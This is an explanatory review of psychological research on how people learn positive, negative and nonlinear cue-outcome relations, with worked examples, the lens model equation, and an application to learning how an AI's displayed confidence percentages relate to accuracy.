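# Learning negative and nonlinear relations from experience, and reading an AI's confidence scores

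## What does it mean to learn how a cue relates to an outcome?

In cue probability learning, a person gradually learns, over many separate occasions, how an imperfect piece of information predicts an outcome. A doctor does this with a new blood test, and a teacher with an entrance exam. Psychologists call the piece of information the cue and the outcome the criterion. They have studied this kind of learning in the laboratory since the 1950s and have found that people learn rising straight-line relations much more readily than relations that fall, bend or jump. Users of AI systems face the same kind of learning problem when a system attaches a percentage to each of its answers and they have to learn from experience how that percentage relates to whether the answer is correct.

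### One trial, step by step

A cue-learning experiment consists of short rounds called trials, often several hundred. In each trial, the participant sees a cue, predicts the criterion, and then sees its true value. Showing the true value is called outcome feedback, and in the simplest version of the experiment it is the only help the participant gets.

Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs by Humans*, describe a version that uses only lines. A bar appears on the left, the participant draws a second bar in the middle as a guess, and a third bar on the right then shows the correct length. Nobody states the rule that links the left bar to the right one, so the participant has to work it out from the pairs. Other experimenters have used the same procedure with different materials. Koh and Meyer had participants respond to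 the duration of a tone with a movement of a certain size, and Naylor and Clark used numbers. After training, experimenters often test participants on new cue values without feedback. This distinguishes participants who have learned a relation they can extend from those who have only memorized the pairs.

All of these are single-cue tasks. In a multiple-cue task, the learner gets several pieces of information at once and also has to work out how much weight each one deserves. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarizes one that Todd and Hammond ran in 1965 with 72 undergraduates. Each card showed a circle of some size, a chord at some position in the circle and a pointer on its edge, and the students estimated a number on the back of the card. Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues whose ideal weights were 0.50,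 0.33 and 0.17. The participants ended up giving them weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, so they ranked the cues correctly but somewhat understated the differences between them. A displayed percentage is one cue, so the single-cue experiments are the closer model for it.

This research has two overlapping names, multiple-cue probability learning and function learning. In *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Little and Lewandowsky (2012) define their subject as how well people can learn imperfect relationships between cues and outcomes, whether the cues come in a few kinds (red or green) or vary continuously (bars of different lengths). When the relation itself is continuous, with or without noise, the research is usually called function learning. In an example from Busemeyer and colleagues, the severity of an infection might be proportional to body temperature plus some random error.

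### Where the method came from

The idea goes back to Egon Brunswik, an Austro-Hungarian psychologist who worked mostly on perception. According to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018), Brunswik held that an organism never has direct access to the distant things it cares about and has to infer them from nearby signs, which are all fallible and often correlated with one another. He pictured this as a lens. The Brunswik Society (2025) uses the weather as an example. Today's temperature is one of the cues through which a person "views" the weather to be predicted, and it is only a probabilistic guide.

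In 1951 Brunswik and Herma studied such a relation in the laboratory. They put the heavier of two objects on one side two or four times as often as on the other, and their participants developed an illusion about weight that depended on which hand held the object. Jan Smedslund ran the first proper cue probability learning study in Oslo in 1955. He concluded that people can learn from several uncertain cues at once, but slowly and inefficiently, and with large differences between individuals.

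Two research programs turned this into a field. In the United States, Kenneth Hammond, who had studied under Brunswik, extended the lens model from perception to clinicians' judgments. In one study from his group, ten clinicians judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. In Sweden, Mats Björkman and his student Berndt Brehmer focused on how people learn the relation itself. In one of Björkman's tasks, participants predicted how long a ball would take to roll down a chute. By 1999, Holzworth could list 315 publications in the field.

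### Five shapes

The cue-criterion relation is the function that gives the average value of the criterion at each value of the cue. Nearly all the relations in the experiments have one of five shapes. The numbers below are invented, and cue and criterion both run from 0 to 100.

A *positive linear* relation rises by the same amount for every equal step in the cue, as a taxi fare does with distance.

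| Cue | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average criterion | 20 | 35 | 50 | 65 | 80 |

In a *negative linear* relation, the outcome falls by the same amount for every equal increase in the cue. For example, at a steady speed, the distance left to drive falls by the same amount every hour.

| Cue | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average criterion | 80 | 65 | 50 | 35 | 20 |

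A relation can also be *rising but curved*. It never turns down, but its steepness changes, as when a debt grows at compound interest. In this example, each increase is twice the one before.

| Cue | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average criterion | 20 | 24 | 32 | 48 | 80 |

An *inverted-U* relation rises to a peak and then falls. A drug's benefit follows this shape if small doses do nothing, moderate doses help, and large doses harm.

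| Cue | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average criterion | 20 | 65 | 80 | 65 | 20 |

A *threshold* relation is nearly flat, jumps within a narrow range of the cue, and is then nearly flat again. The chance of missing a train follows this pattern as one leaves home later. In the example, the outcome rises 60 points in total, 54 of them between cue values of 50 and 70.

| Cue | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
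|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average criterion | 20 | 22 | 24 | 78 | 80 |

A relation is monotone if it never changes direction. Of the five, only the inverted-U is not monotone, because the outcome rises with the cue up to the peak and falls after it.

### Shape is one thing, noise another

The tables give averages. On any single trial, the criterion may be above or below its average, and how much it varies around that average is a separate property of the task.

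The correlation between a cue and a criterion, which psychologists call the cue validity, runs from −1 to +1. Its sign reflects whether the straight line relating them rises or falls, and its size reflects how tightly the points cluster around that line. In the positive linear table, if all five cue values come up equally often and the criterion is always 4 points above or below its average for the cue value, with equal chances, the cue validity is about 0.98. It drops to about 0.80 if the criterion is instead 16 points above or below that average, even though the line and the best prediction at every cue value stay the same.

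Experimenters can therefore vary direction and noise independently. In 1968, Naylor and Clark did this with nine groups of ten undergraduates, giving each student 200 trials. Cue validity ranged from −0.80 to +0.80 in steps of 0.20, so a group with a falling relation could be compared with a group whose relation was rising and equally noisy. Without that control, a group might have learned slowly because its relation had a harder shape or only because its task was noisier.

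### Two ways to score a learner

Counting correct answers makes little sense when the criterion is a quantity. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that if a patient's artery is 79 percent blocked, a prediction of 78 percent is excellent but would be counted as wrong. Researchers use two other measures. *Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the prediction and the true value, regardless of direction. *Achievement* is the correlation between a person's predictions and the criterion across trials. Dhami and Mumpower cite a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth in which achievement averaged 0.56 across 249 studies.

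Achievement measures whether predictions rise and fall with the criterion, so a constant offset or a wrong scale does not lower it. In a task without noise, someone whose every prediction is 20 points too high has a perfect achievement of 1 but a mean absolute error of 20.

Correlation has another limitation, which matters more for nonlinear relations. The inverted-U table above contains no noise, so anyone who knows the cue and the rule knows the criterion exactly. Yet its cue validity is zero. To compute a correlation, one takes each value's difference from the mean of its variable, multiplies the two differences for each pair, and adds up the products. Both means here are 50, and the products add up to zero.

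| Cue | Distance from mean | Criterion | Distance from mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40 | 20 | −30 | +1200 |
| 30 | −20 | 65 | +15 | −300 |
| 50 | 0 | 80 | +30 | 0 |
| 70 | +20 | 65 | +15 | +300 |
| 90 | +40 | 20 | −30 | −1200 |

The products from the rising half cancel those from the falling half, so the correlation is zero. A cue validity of zero means only that no straight line through the data helps predict the outcome, even though the cue may be perfectly informative.

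Suppose a learner assumes a rising straight line and predicts 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 for the five cue values. The errors are 0, 30, 30, 0 and 60, a mean of 24 points, and achievement is zero. A person who ignored the cue and answered 50 every time would also miss by 24 points on average. Someone who had learned the inverted U would make no errors.

Hammond's group had a formula that keeps the straight-line part of performance apart from the rest. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published it in 1964, and Tucker simplified it the same year into what researchers now call the lens model equation:

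$$r_a = G\,R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r_a$ is achievement. $R_e$ is the correlation between the criterion and the best linear formula based on the cues, and $R_s$ is the corresponding correlation for the person's predictions. $G$ measures how well those two linear formulas agree. $C$ measures the agreement between person and world that the two formulas leave out, including agreement that comes from knowing a curved relation. Dhami and Mumpower describe $R_e$ as an upper limit on achievement, since nobody can predict an inconsistent world consistently well. This limit holds as long as the nonlinear term is negligible, as they report Stewart found it to be in most judgment tasks. It does not hold for the inverted-U table, where $R_e$ is zero. A person who has mastered that relation has an $R_s$ of zero and a $C$ of 1, so the formula gives an achievement of 1.

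### An AI's confidence as a cue

When an AI shows "80 percent" beside an answer, that score is a cue, and the criterion is whether the answer is right. The cue-criterion relation is the AI's calibration curve, which plots its actual accuracy against the confidence it displays. The user may predict explicitly, by estimating the chance that the answer is right, or implicitly, by deciding whether to accept the answer or check it.

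Perfect calibration is a positive linear relation in which the displayed confidence always equals the percentage of answers that are right. For example, 60 percent of the answers shown at 60 percent confidence are right, as are 90 percent of those shown at 90 percent. A relation can be positive and linear without being calibrated. An AI might display 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent and be right 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 percent of the time. If a user took those displays at face value, their estimates would correlate perfectly with the AI's true accuracy but would be 10 points too high on average and 20 points too high at the top. Real confidence curves may also bend, which would make the relation harder to learn.

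The line-length task differs in one respect from learning to read an AI's confidence scores. The third bar is a quantity, so seeing it once gives the learner a point on or near the curve. A user who checks an AI's answer learns only whether it was right or wrong, not a value such as 80 percent. Some cue-learning research also uses two-valued outcomes. Björkman in 1969 used a task with two cue values and two outcomes, and Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, used binary cues and binary events. But Castellan also gave participants periodic messages, such as their percentage of correct responses or how valid each cue was. An AI user who learns from outcomes alone has to build up such figures from memory.

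Even an ideal cue looks noisy when the feedback is only right or wrong. If a perfectly calibrated AI shows 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent confidence equally often, the correlation between its confidence and whether it is right is only about 0.31. A small sample can also make a calibrated AI look overconfident or hide real overconfidence. Among ten answers shown at 90 percent, a perfectly calibrated AI will get eight or fewer right about 26 percent of the time, while an AI whose true accuracy is 80 percent will get nine or ten right about 38 percent of the time.

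It also means that one of the two scores, mean absolute error against single outcomes, can favor the user with the worse estimate. Suppose answers at some confidence level are right 80 percent of the time. A user who correctly puts the chance at 80 percent is off by 20 points when the answer is right and by 80 when it is wrong, which averages 32. A user who always puts it at 100 percent is off by 0 when the answer is right and by 100 when it is wrong, which averages 20. Measured against the calibration curve, the first user's error is zero and the second's is 20 points, but only someone with a long record of the AI's answers can draw that curve.

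## How much harder is a falling relation than a rising one?

A rising line and a falling line can be mirror images, with the same steepness, noise and range of values. If people still learn one more easily, the direction must be the reason. Most experimenters who have made this comparison found that people learn the falling line more slowly. They agree less about whether people learning the falling line eventually catch up.

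Björkman ran an early pencil-and-paper test with twelve-year-olds in 1965. According to Holzworth's summary, the children learned which line lengths went together. One group trained on a rising relation, in which longer lines had longer partners, and the other on a falling relation, in which longer lines had shorter partners. The rising group learned significantly more effectively, as Björkman had predicted. It also did better on new lines, both between and beyond the trained lengths, so it probably understood the relation better too.

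### The trouble with copying

Part of such a difference could arise without any learning. A child who doesn't know what to do may draw a line as long as the one on the page, which is often a good answer on a rising relation. In the earlier tables of linear relations, someone who repeats the cue is off by an average of 6 points on the rising relation and 42 on the falling one.

Eisler and Spolander's 1970 experiment, which Holzworth also summarizes, removed this advantage. They divided 21 sixth graders into three equal groups and gave each group a different linear function, with the values shown as distances marked on straight lines. Two of the functions rose and one fell. The experimenters kept the sum of the squared differences between cue and criterion the same for every group, so copying the cue would have produced the same total squared error in each. In the example above, this would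 require shifting the whole rising line up by 49 points. All three groups performed about equally well.

Eisler and Spolander's experiment is the main result on the other side, but it had only seven children per group. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, at least about 1.6 standard deviations, so a moderate handicap for the falling relation could easily have gone unnoticed. Eisler and Spolander did see some learning in the falling group, and they concluded that the children had learned a principle rather than a function. A child might have grasped that one distance gets shorter as the other gets longer without learning by how much. The experiment gives a good reason to suspect that copying exaggerates the handicap when cue and answer are the same kind of thing, but it is too small to show that the handicap disappears.

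Comparisons of rising and falling lines also need to control for steepness. In 1972, De Klerk, Oppe and Truijens had eight men learn four different rising lines and found that performance depended largely on the slope. Comparing a gentle rising line with a steep falling one would therefore show little about the effect of direction.

### Nine groups of students

Naylor and Clark's 1968 experiment meets that requirement. Eight of their nine groups formed matched pairs, one rising and one falling, with cue validities of the same size, and the ninth group had a worthless cue. For the group with a validity of −0.80, Busemeyer and colleagues give the rule as

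$$z = 90 - 0.80x + \text{error}$$

where $x$ is the cue and $z$ the criterion. The group with a validity of +0.80 had a line of the same steepness that rose. If cue and criterion both averaged 50, its rule was

$$z = 10 + 0.80x + \text{error}$$

The cues had the same distribution in both groups, and so did the criteria. In each group, random error made up 36 percent of the variance in the criterion, since 1 − 0.80² = 0.36.

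Naylor and Clark compared how closely the students' predictions followed the cue with how closely the criterion followed it. According to Holzworth, students with rising relations "overmatched", meaning that their predictions correlated with the cue more strongly than the criterion did, and the excess grew as the cue got weaker. Students with falling relations consistently "undermatched", so their predictions followed the cue less closely than the criterion did. Naylor and Clark attributed this to a general tendency to think of relatedness as positive.

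Overmatching may sound like a mistake, but it helps. The best prediction at each cue value is the average criterion for that value, so an ideal learner's predictions lie exactly on the line and correlate perfectly with the cue, however noisy the criterion is. Undermatching costs accuracy. With one cue and a straight-line relation, the lens model equation reduces to a simple product, as long as the learner's deviations from a straight line are unrelated to the noise:

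$$\text{achievement} = \text{cue validity} \times \text{correlation between cue and prediction}$$

If the cue validity is −0.80, a learner whose predictions correlate −1 with the cue has an achievement of 0.80, the highest possible for a linear rule. A correlation of −0.60 gives an achievement of 0.48. A learner who confidently applies a rising rule has a correlation of +1 and an achievement of −0.80.

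By the same formula, a student who merely repeats each cue has an achievement of 0.80 in the rising task and −0.80 in the falling task from the first trial, without having learned anything. In the falling task, the student has to abandon this habit before improving. Busemeyer and colleagues plot achievement by block of trials for these two groups, and the rising group's curve is higher. They describe the faster learning of rising lines as well replicated. But a gap between two such curves can come from different starting levels, rates of improvement or final levels.

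Invented learning curves show how easily an average hides the difference:

| Block of trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, rising relation | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Achievement, falling relation | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Both groups end at the same level, but the falling group's average over all five blocks is little more than half the rising group's.

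### Do slower learners catch up?

In 1973 Brehmer tried to separate the speed of learning from the final level of performance. In three experiments with 96 high school students, he varied the sign and size of the correlation between cue and criterion, the slope of the line and the amount of noise. By Holzworth's account, the students learned rising relations faster than falling ones, but their final performance depended only on the cue-criterion correlation. The natural reading is that direction affected how quickly they learned but not their final performance, though the wording leaves some doubt because a correlation has a sign as well as a size. By the end, the students' predictions followed the cue more closely than the criterion did, which Naylor and Clark had found only in their rising groups.

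Brehmer's students also learned the noisier tasks faster. Noise lowers the highest achievement anyone can reach, so they may have needed less improvement to reach it. Faster learning therefore does not always mean better prediction. Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, cites the same experiments as evidence that noise impairs the learning of falling relations but not rising ones. That is hard to reconcile with Holzworth's summary.

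Several differences between the two designs could explain why Naylor and Clark's falling groups fell short and Brehmer's apparently did not. The simplest is when performance was measured. A score that includes the early trials is lowered by a slow start, as in the invented curves, whereas Brehmer looked at the level his students finally reached. Some of Naylor and Clark's students, particularly those with weak cues, may also have needed more than 200 trials. If a cue's true validity is −0.20, about one in five samples of 20 trials will show a rising trend, while at −0.80 this practically never happens. A student who expects a rising relation and has a weak falling cue will therefore keep finding stretches of trials that seem to confirm the expectation.

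Group size also matters, because in a group of ten, two or three students who never found the right direction could lower the average. Age is a less likely explanation, since Naylor and Clark's undergraduates should, if anything, have done better than high school students.

Brehmer's design is better suited to testing how well people eventually learn a falling relation, and his result fits most of the other evidence. Busemeyer and colleagues note that people can learn a simple linear relation in far fewer than a hundred trials. So with a single, reasonably strong cue, a falling relation seems mainly to take longer to learn than a rising one. The evidence that people eventually learn both equally well is weaker when the cue is poor.

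### Finding the direction and using it

To predict well from a falling cue, a person has to discover that it falls and then apply that knowledge on every trial. Either step could cause the delay. In 1971 Brehmer studied the second step by having people assign numbers to lines according to different rules. Holzworth reports that they were more skilled with the rising linear rule than with the falling one, so applying a falling rule seems to take some extra effort, separate from the effort of discovering it.

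That effort is probably the smaller part of the problem. Participants in *Learning of Negative Cue Validities as a Function of Statistical Sophistication* had two cues, both negatively related to the criterion. More detailed information about the relations and about negative linear functions greatly improved their achievement. Those who got thorough instruction could use a negative rule immediately, although people can need many trials to discover one themselves. Participants with more mathematical training also did better on every measure.

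### When several cues point different ways

A learner with one cue, such as a displayed confidence percentage, has only one direction to find, but a learner with several has to find the direction of each, which psychologists call its polarity. The problem is clearest with binary cues, such as a symptom that is present or absent, where the learner has to discover whether each cue's presence makes the outcome more or less likely. Four binary cues allow 16 combinations of directions.

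For some time, research on feedback in such tasks looked contradictory. When cues and outcomes were quantities, most studies found that at least some kinds of additional feedback worked better than outcome feedback alone. When they were categories, additional feedback made no difference or even did harm. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009), by David Shanks and his co-authors, reports three experiments with categorical cues, in which additional feedback did help if it allowed people to infer the polarity, or direction, of the cues. Direction was the information participants had lacked. Once they had it, they appeared to use a linear strategy, adding up the evidence from each cue, although this strategy has limits when the environment is nonlinear, as it was here.

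People have the same difficulty with quantitative cues when some have a rising relation to the outcome and others a falling one. Rolison had students at the University of Plymouth judge the suitability of job applicants from four personality tests, each scored on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Two tests mattered equally and the other two were irrelevant. The students got 80 trials with feedback, in which noise made up a quarter of the variance, and then 40 test trials without feedback. A third experiment used house prices instead of job applicants. The table gives average achievement in the test trials.

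| | Two positive cues | One positive, one negative | Two negative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with memory task | 0.66 | 0.24 | not tested |
| Experiment 1, without memory task | 0.60 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Experiment 2, with memory task | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2, without memory task | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Experiment 3, first set of instructions | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 3, second set of instructions | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

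The students did best with two positive cues in every row. More surprisingly, they did worse with one negative cue than with two. Getting the direction of one cue wrong can greatly reduce achievement. In the mixed task, the true criterion is the first cue minus the second. Someone who adds the two cues instead has an expected achievement of zero, because the cue they have backwards cancels the benefit of the one they have right. Someone who ignores the negative cue and uses the positive one perfectly scores about 0.71.

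Real students are less consistent than that. In Experiment 1 they averaged 0.63 even with two positive cues, and the same inconsistency would reduce 0.71 to about 0.45. They averaged only 0.17 in the mixed task, which is too low for them to have simply overlooked the negative cue. Either many of them used it the wrong way round, or the effort of working it out also made them use the positive cue less well. Two negative cues may be easier because they point the same way, so a learner who notices that the predictions are backwards can reverse them all at once.

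### Working memory

Rolison tested whether it takes deliberate mental work to hold a wrong hypothesis, notice that it fails and try another. In the first experiment, half of the 80 students had to remember the positions of four dots in a grid during each test trial. This should have lowered their scores if judging from cues used working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information for a few seconds. Instead, they scored slightly higher than the other students, though the difference was not statistically significant.

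But Rolison added the dots only after the students had finished learning, and the learning itself looks different. In three experiments, Rolison, Evans and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Working Memory Capacity in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, measured each person's working memory capacity. People with more capacity did better on tasks that contained negative cues, but capacity was unrelated to performance on some of the other tasks. Rolison, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Dual-processes in learning and judgment*, concluded from two further experiments that automatic processes help people learn positive cues, and that the need for controlled attention and deliberate hypothesis testing depends on whether a cue is positive or negative.

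Comparing the students' performance with their stated beliefs supports the same conclusion. After the first experiment, Rolison asked them to rate whether each test was positive, negative or irrelevant and how sure they were, then calculated how well they would have done by following those ratings. With two positive cues, they had done significantly better than that, so they had learned something about the cues that they could not put into words. In the mixed task, they had not done significantly better than they would have by following their ratings.

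If learning a falling cue takes deliberate effort, some people should succeed and others fail, and the scores support this. The test statistics in Rolison's first experiment imply that individual scores were about twice as spread out in the mixed task as in the task with two positive cues. If the mixed-task scores followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten students scored below zero, although chance alone will push some low scores below zero in a test of only 40 trials.

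Nearly any group that has to learn a falling relation from outcomes can therefore be expected to start slowly. With a single clear cue and enough trials, most people seem to overcome the slow start. After 80 trials with cues that point in different directions, some of Rolison's students had overcome it, but many were still predicting little better than chance.

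## How much harder are curved, inverted-U and threshold relations?

A learner who expects a rising line only has to correct the direction if the line falls, but no straight line fits a relation that bends. After reviewing the single-cue experiments, Busemeyer and colleagues suggested a tentative order of difficulty. Rising straight lines are the easiest to learn, followed by rising curves, relations that only fall, relations that change direction once, like the inverted U, and finally relations that go up and down repeatedly. The place of falling relations in this order rests on comparisons between straight lines, so a falling line could still be easier to learn than a sharply bent rising curve.

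The invented examples of the five shapes illustrate how much accuracy a learner loses by treating each bent relation as a straight line. In the table, the learner predicts from the best-fitting straight line, first without noise and then with noise that always puts the criterion 16 points above or below its average. Someone who knows the true relation misses by 0 points without noise and by 16 with it.

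| Relation | Correlation between cue and average criterion | Average miss without noise | Average miss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising but curved | 0.93 | 7 | 16 |
| Threshold | 0.89 | 10 | 17 |
| Inverted-U | 0 | 24 | 24 |

On the rising curve, predicting from a straight line instead of the curve doesn't increase the average miss. The line is never more than about 10 points from the curve, which is less than the noise, so it brings the prediction closer to the outcome on half of the trials and takes it further away by the same amount on the other half. With bell-shaped noise of the same standard deviation, the line would add about 12 percent to the average miss. Either way, a learner who judges by the size of recent errors has little reason to give up the line. On the inverted U, the best line is flat, so it does no better than ignoring the cue.

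### Curves that only rise

People generally learn rising curves more slowly than rising lines. Busemeyer and colleagues apply this to exponential curves (which get steeper), logarithmic curves (which flatten out) and S-shaped logistic curves. They base it on experiments by Eunhee Byun (1995) and by Edward Delosh and co-authors (1996).

People do learn such curves, though, given enough trials. In a 1969 experiment that Holzworth summarizes, Summers, Summers and Karkau showed undergraduates slides of simulated blood cells and had them predict each cell's age from two of its visible features. Each of four groups of 16 faced one kind of relation, which was linear, multiplicative or exponential. The students tended to start with a linear rule. Over 640 trials, their use of the nonlinear part became increasingly valid, and most students' predictions came to match their own group's relation better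 than the others.

In Sawyer's 1991 experiment, noise affected how 155 students learned relations that rose throughout but were not straight. When the cue predicted the criterion well, they began with a straight line and gradually bent it to fit. When it predicted less well, they tried other shapes and eventually went back to a rising straight line. The number of trials also affected how closely they matched the true curve. The table suggests that students who went back to a straight line could still have predicted nearly as accurately as the noise allowed, even though they had the wrong idea of the relation.

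Several experimenters used J-shaped relations, which combine a straight trend with a curve. In 1974, De Klerk and Vroon compared a J, a reversed J and a U, with eight people learning each. The J was the easiest and the U the hardest, though performance improved gradually with training. Brehmer later had 32 undergraduates learn positive and negative J-shaped relations, and they learned the positive ones more efficiently. These experiments are small, but they agree, and they suggest that falling relations are harder to learn than rising ones even when they are curved. Brehmer's students also did better when the cue was more valid, as Sawyer's participants did.

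### Straight on which scale?

A well-known 1991 result from Koh and Meyer seems to contradict this order. They found that people learned a curve, the power function, more easily than a straight line. Koh (1993), in *Induction of combination rules in two-dimensional function learning*, says that participants saw a line and had to produce a response of the right duration for its length. (The tone and movement mentioned earlier come from Busemeyer and colleagues' description of the task.) Participants learned the power function quickly and accurately. When the correct rule was a logarithmic function, or a straight line that started above zero, their early responses were systematically off, as if they had assumed a power function. These errors gradually disappeared with practice.

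A power function has the form

$$y = a\,x^{b}$$

Doubling the cue $x$ always multiplies the criterion $y$ by the same factor, whatever the starting value. If $b$ is 0.5, for example, making the cue four times as large always doubles the criterion. On ordinary graph paper this is a curve that flattens out. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log a + b \log x$$

which is a straight line. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 20 to 40. A person who thinks about both quantities in ratios, as "twice as long" rather than "10 millimeters longer", would find the power function straight and the ordinary line bent.

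Koh tested this further with five students, who saw lines that varied in both length and angle. The correct duration $D$, in milliseconds, was

$$D = 71.06\,L^{0.32}A^{0.32}$$

where $L$ is the length in millimeters and $A$ the angle in degrees. Doubling the length therefore made the correct duration about 25 percent longer at every angle. The students had three sessions of 600 trials each, with feedback on about two thirds of the trials, but they performed nearly as well in the first half of the first session as in the last half of the third. In a second experiment, the correct duration was the sum of two ordinary straight-line relations. This is the kind of rule that people had found easier in most earlier research, yet here the participants made systematic errors at first.

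Koh's explanation reconciles the two sets of results. People may always prefer straight lines but, for some kinds of quantities, convert both to a logarithmic scale first. Most experiments that favored ordinary straight lines used numbers or line lengths for both cue and criterion. A displayed confidence is a number, so people probably read it on the ordinary scale, but this is only an inference from the type of material.

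Rescaling the cue can straighten any relation that always rises, by stretching the scale where the curve is steep and compressing it where the curve is flat. It can't straighten an inverted U, because the criterion rises and then falls on any scale that keeps the cue values in order. So the choice of scale may change which rising relation is easiest to learn, but it can't explain why people find relations that change direction so much harder.

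### Thresholds

The logistic curve is the closest of the rising curves to a threshold relation. With the same range as the earlier examples and its midpoint at a cue value of 50, it has the formula

$$y = 20 + \frac{60}{1 + e^{-k(x-50)}}$$

The number $k$ sets how abrupt the rise is. Two values of $k$ give very different relations:

| Cue | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion, $k$ = 0.05 | 27 | 36 | 50 | 64 | 73 |
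| Criterion, $k$ = 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 80 |

The gentle curve is almost a straight line, with a correlation above 0.99 between cue and criterion, and the steep one is close to a jump.

Busemeyer and colleagues, citing Sawyer, report that when people learn S-shaped curves of this kind, their predictions early in training correlate most highly with a straight line. As training continues, the correlation with the true curve grows steadily and overtakes the correlation with the line. This suggests that people can learn a gradual threshold by starting with a line and bending it, but it is weaker evidence about a sudden jump, where the line has to bend much further.

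Learners who are still using a line will make their largest errors next to the jump, predicting too high just below it and too low just above it. In the invented threshold relation, the best line predicts 45 at a cue value of 50, where the average outcome is 24, and 62 at a cue value of 70, where the average is 78. Someone deciding where to start trusting a cue needs accurate predictions in this range.

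People might also learn a sudden jump more easily than a gradual one. Busemeyer and colleagues count tasks with an abrupt jump as category learning, in which people sort cases into classes such as healthy and ill. A learner who notices that the outcomes fall into two groups only has to find the cue value that separates them. Busemeyer and colleagues also report that people learn continuous relations faster than arbitrary categorical ones, but the arbitrary relations in those comparisons matched cues and outcomes erratically. Threshold relations are far more orderly, so the comparisons don't show that thresholds are hard to learn. Judging by the logistic curves, people should need more time to learn a threshold than a rising line and less than for an inverted U, unless they treat the threshold as a sorting problem from the start.

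### Relations that change direction

Carroll ran one of the first experiments on a relation that can change direction. As Holzworth describes it, the cue was a V-shaped mark at one of 26 positions along a narrow rectangle, and participants responded by marking a line below it. They learned the correct responses for 15 of the positions and were then tested on all 26. The rule was linear in two of the six conditions and quadratic in a third, meaning it included the square of the cue. A quadratic curve is a U or an inverted U if its turning point lies within the range of the cue. In the other three conditions, Carroll paired cues and responses at random.

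People learned pairs that followed a rule more efficiently than random pairs, and they extended the rule to the 11 positions they had not practiced. Even with random pairs, their responses changed smoothly with the cue, although nothing in the task supported this. People seem to assume that nearby cue values have similar outcomes, which helps with an inverted U as much as with a line. The inverted U must therefore be hard for a more specific reason than being unfamiliar.

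Busemeyer and colleagues cite Carroll's experiment and eight other studies as evidence that people learn monotone relations faster than relations that change direction. In one of these studies, by Delosh in 1995, participants learned both a falling line and a rising exponential curve faster than a quadratic relation that changed direction. An inverted U both bends and falls, but neither property alone made a relation as hard to learn as changing direction did.

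In De Klerk and Oppe's 1972 experiment, sixteen participants learned either a linear or a quadratic relation, with more or less noise. According to Holzworth, the linear relation was easier, and more noise made the task harder. Participants given the quadratic relation first tried to get its linear part right and only then worked on the curve.

The linear part of a symmetrical inverted U is flat, so a learner who starts with a rising line has to flatten it. This stage could be discouraging. In the earlier invented example, the average error stays at 24 points as the learner gradually flattens the rising line into a constant prediction of 50, because smaller errors at high cue values are exactly offset by larger ones at low values. The learner is making progress, since the largest error shrinks from 60 points to 30, but the average error doesn't begin to fall until the predictions start to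 curve.

People seem to have difficulty learning the shape of a curved relation rather than the general level of the outcomes. In 1976, Brehmer compared rising lines, falling lines, U-shaped relations and inverted-U relations. His 16 participants learned the mean and spread of the outcomes about equally well for curves and lines.

Sniezek and Naylor tested 156 college students in two experiments in 1978. In the first, students performed better with rising and falling lines than with an inverted U, whether the cue values were real quantities or only labels. This is puzzling because labels have no order, so they can't form a line or a curve. Either the students gave the labels an order anyway, or the tasks differed in something besides shape, such as how often each outcome occurred. Such differences could also explain part of the handicap in other experiments.

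Cyclic relations, which go up and down at least twice, are the hardest in the order. The evidence comes from a single experiment, in which Byun compared a sine wave with a quadratic relation. Busemeyer and colleagues still consider the conclusion safe because the difference was so robust. They also mention that people can learn a cyclic relation, though this applies to tasks with only one cue.

### One linear cue and one nonlinear cue

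Many predictions combine a cue that has a linear relation to the outcome with one that doesn't. Hammond and Summers studied this in 1965 with 30 participants. Either cue alone predicted the outcome only partly, but the two together predicted it perfectly.

In a task like this, people can do fairly well without understanding the nonlinear cue. Suppose the cues are unrelated to each other and the linear cue accounts for a share $p$ of the variance in the criterion. Someone who uses that cue perfectly and ignores the other has an achievement of $\sqrt{p}$. If each cue accounts for half of the variance, as in Rolison's mixed task, this is 0.71. It is 0.89 if the linear cue accounts for 80 percent and 0.45 if it accounts for 20 percent.

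According to Holzworth, Hammond and Summers's participants went on to improve both their overall accuracy and their use of the nonlinear cue, and the instructions they received made a difference. In a 1966 follow-up with 90 participants, Summers and Hammond varied how much of the variance was linear and how much people knew about the task. Both affected people's accuracy and how much they relied on each cue.

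In two experiments that Brehmer published in 1973, pairs of undergraduates learned from each other as well as from outcomes. In one experiment, with 48 pairs, people clearly preferred linear cues. They gave less weight to nonlinear cues, and less still when they used them together with linear ones. They also did worse when only the nonlinear cue mattered than when only the linear one did. The other experiment, with 54 pairs, divided validity between the cues in five ways. People learned the systematic features of the task equally well in every condition, but their achievement was lower when the nonlinear cue dominated because they used the cues less systematically.

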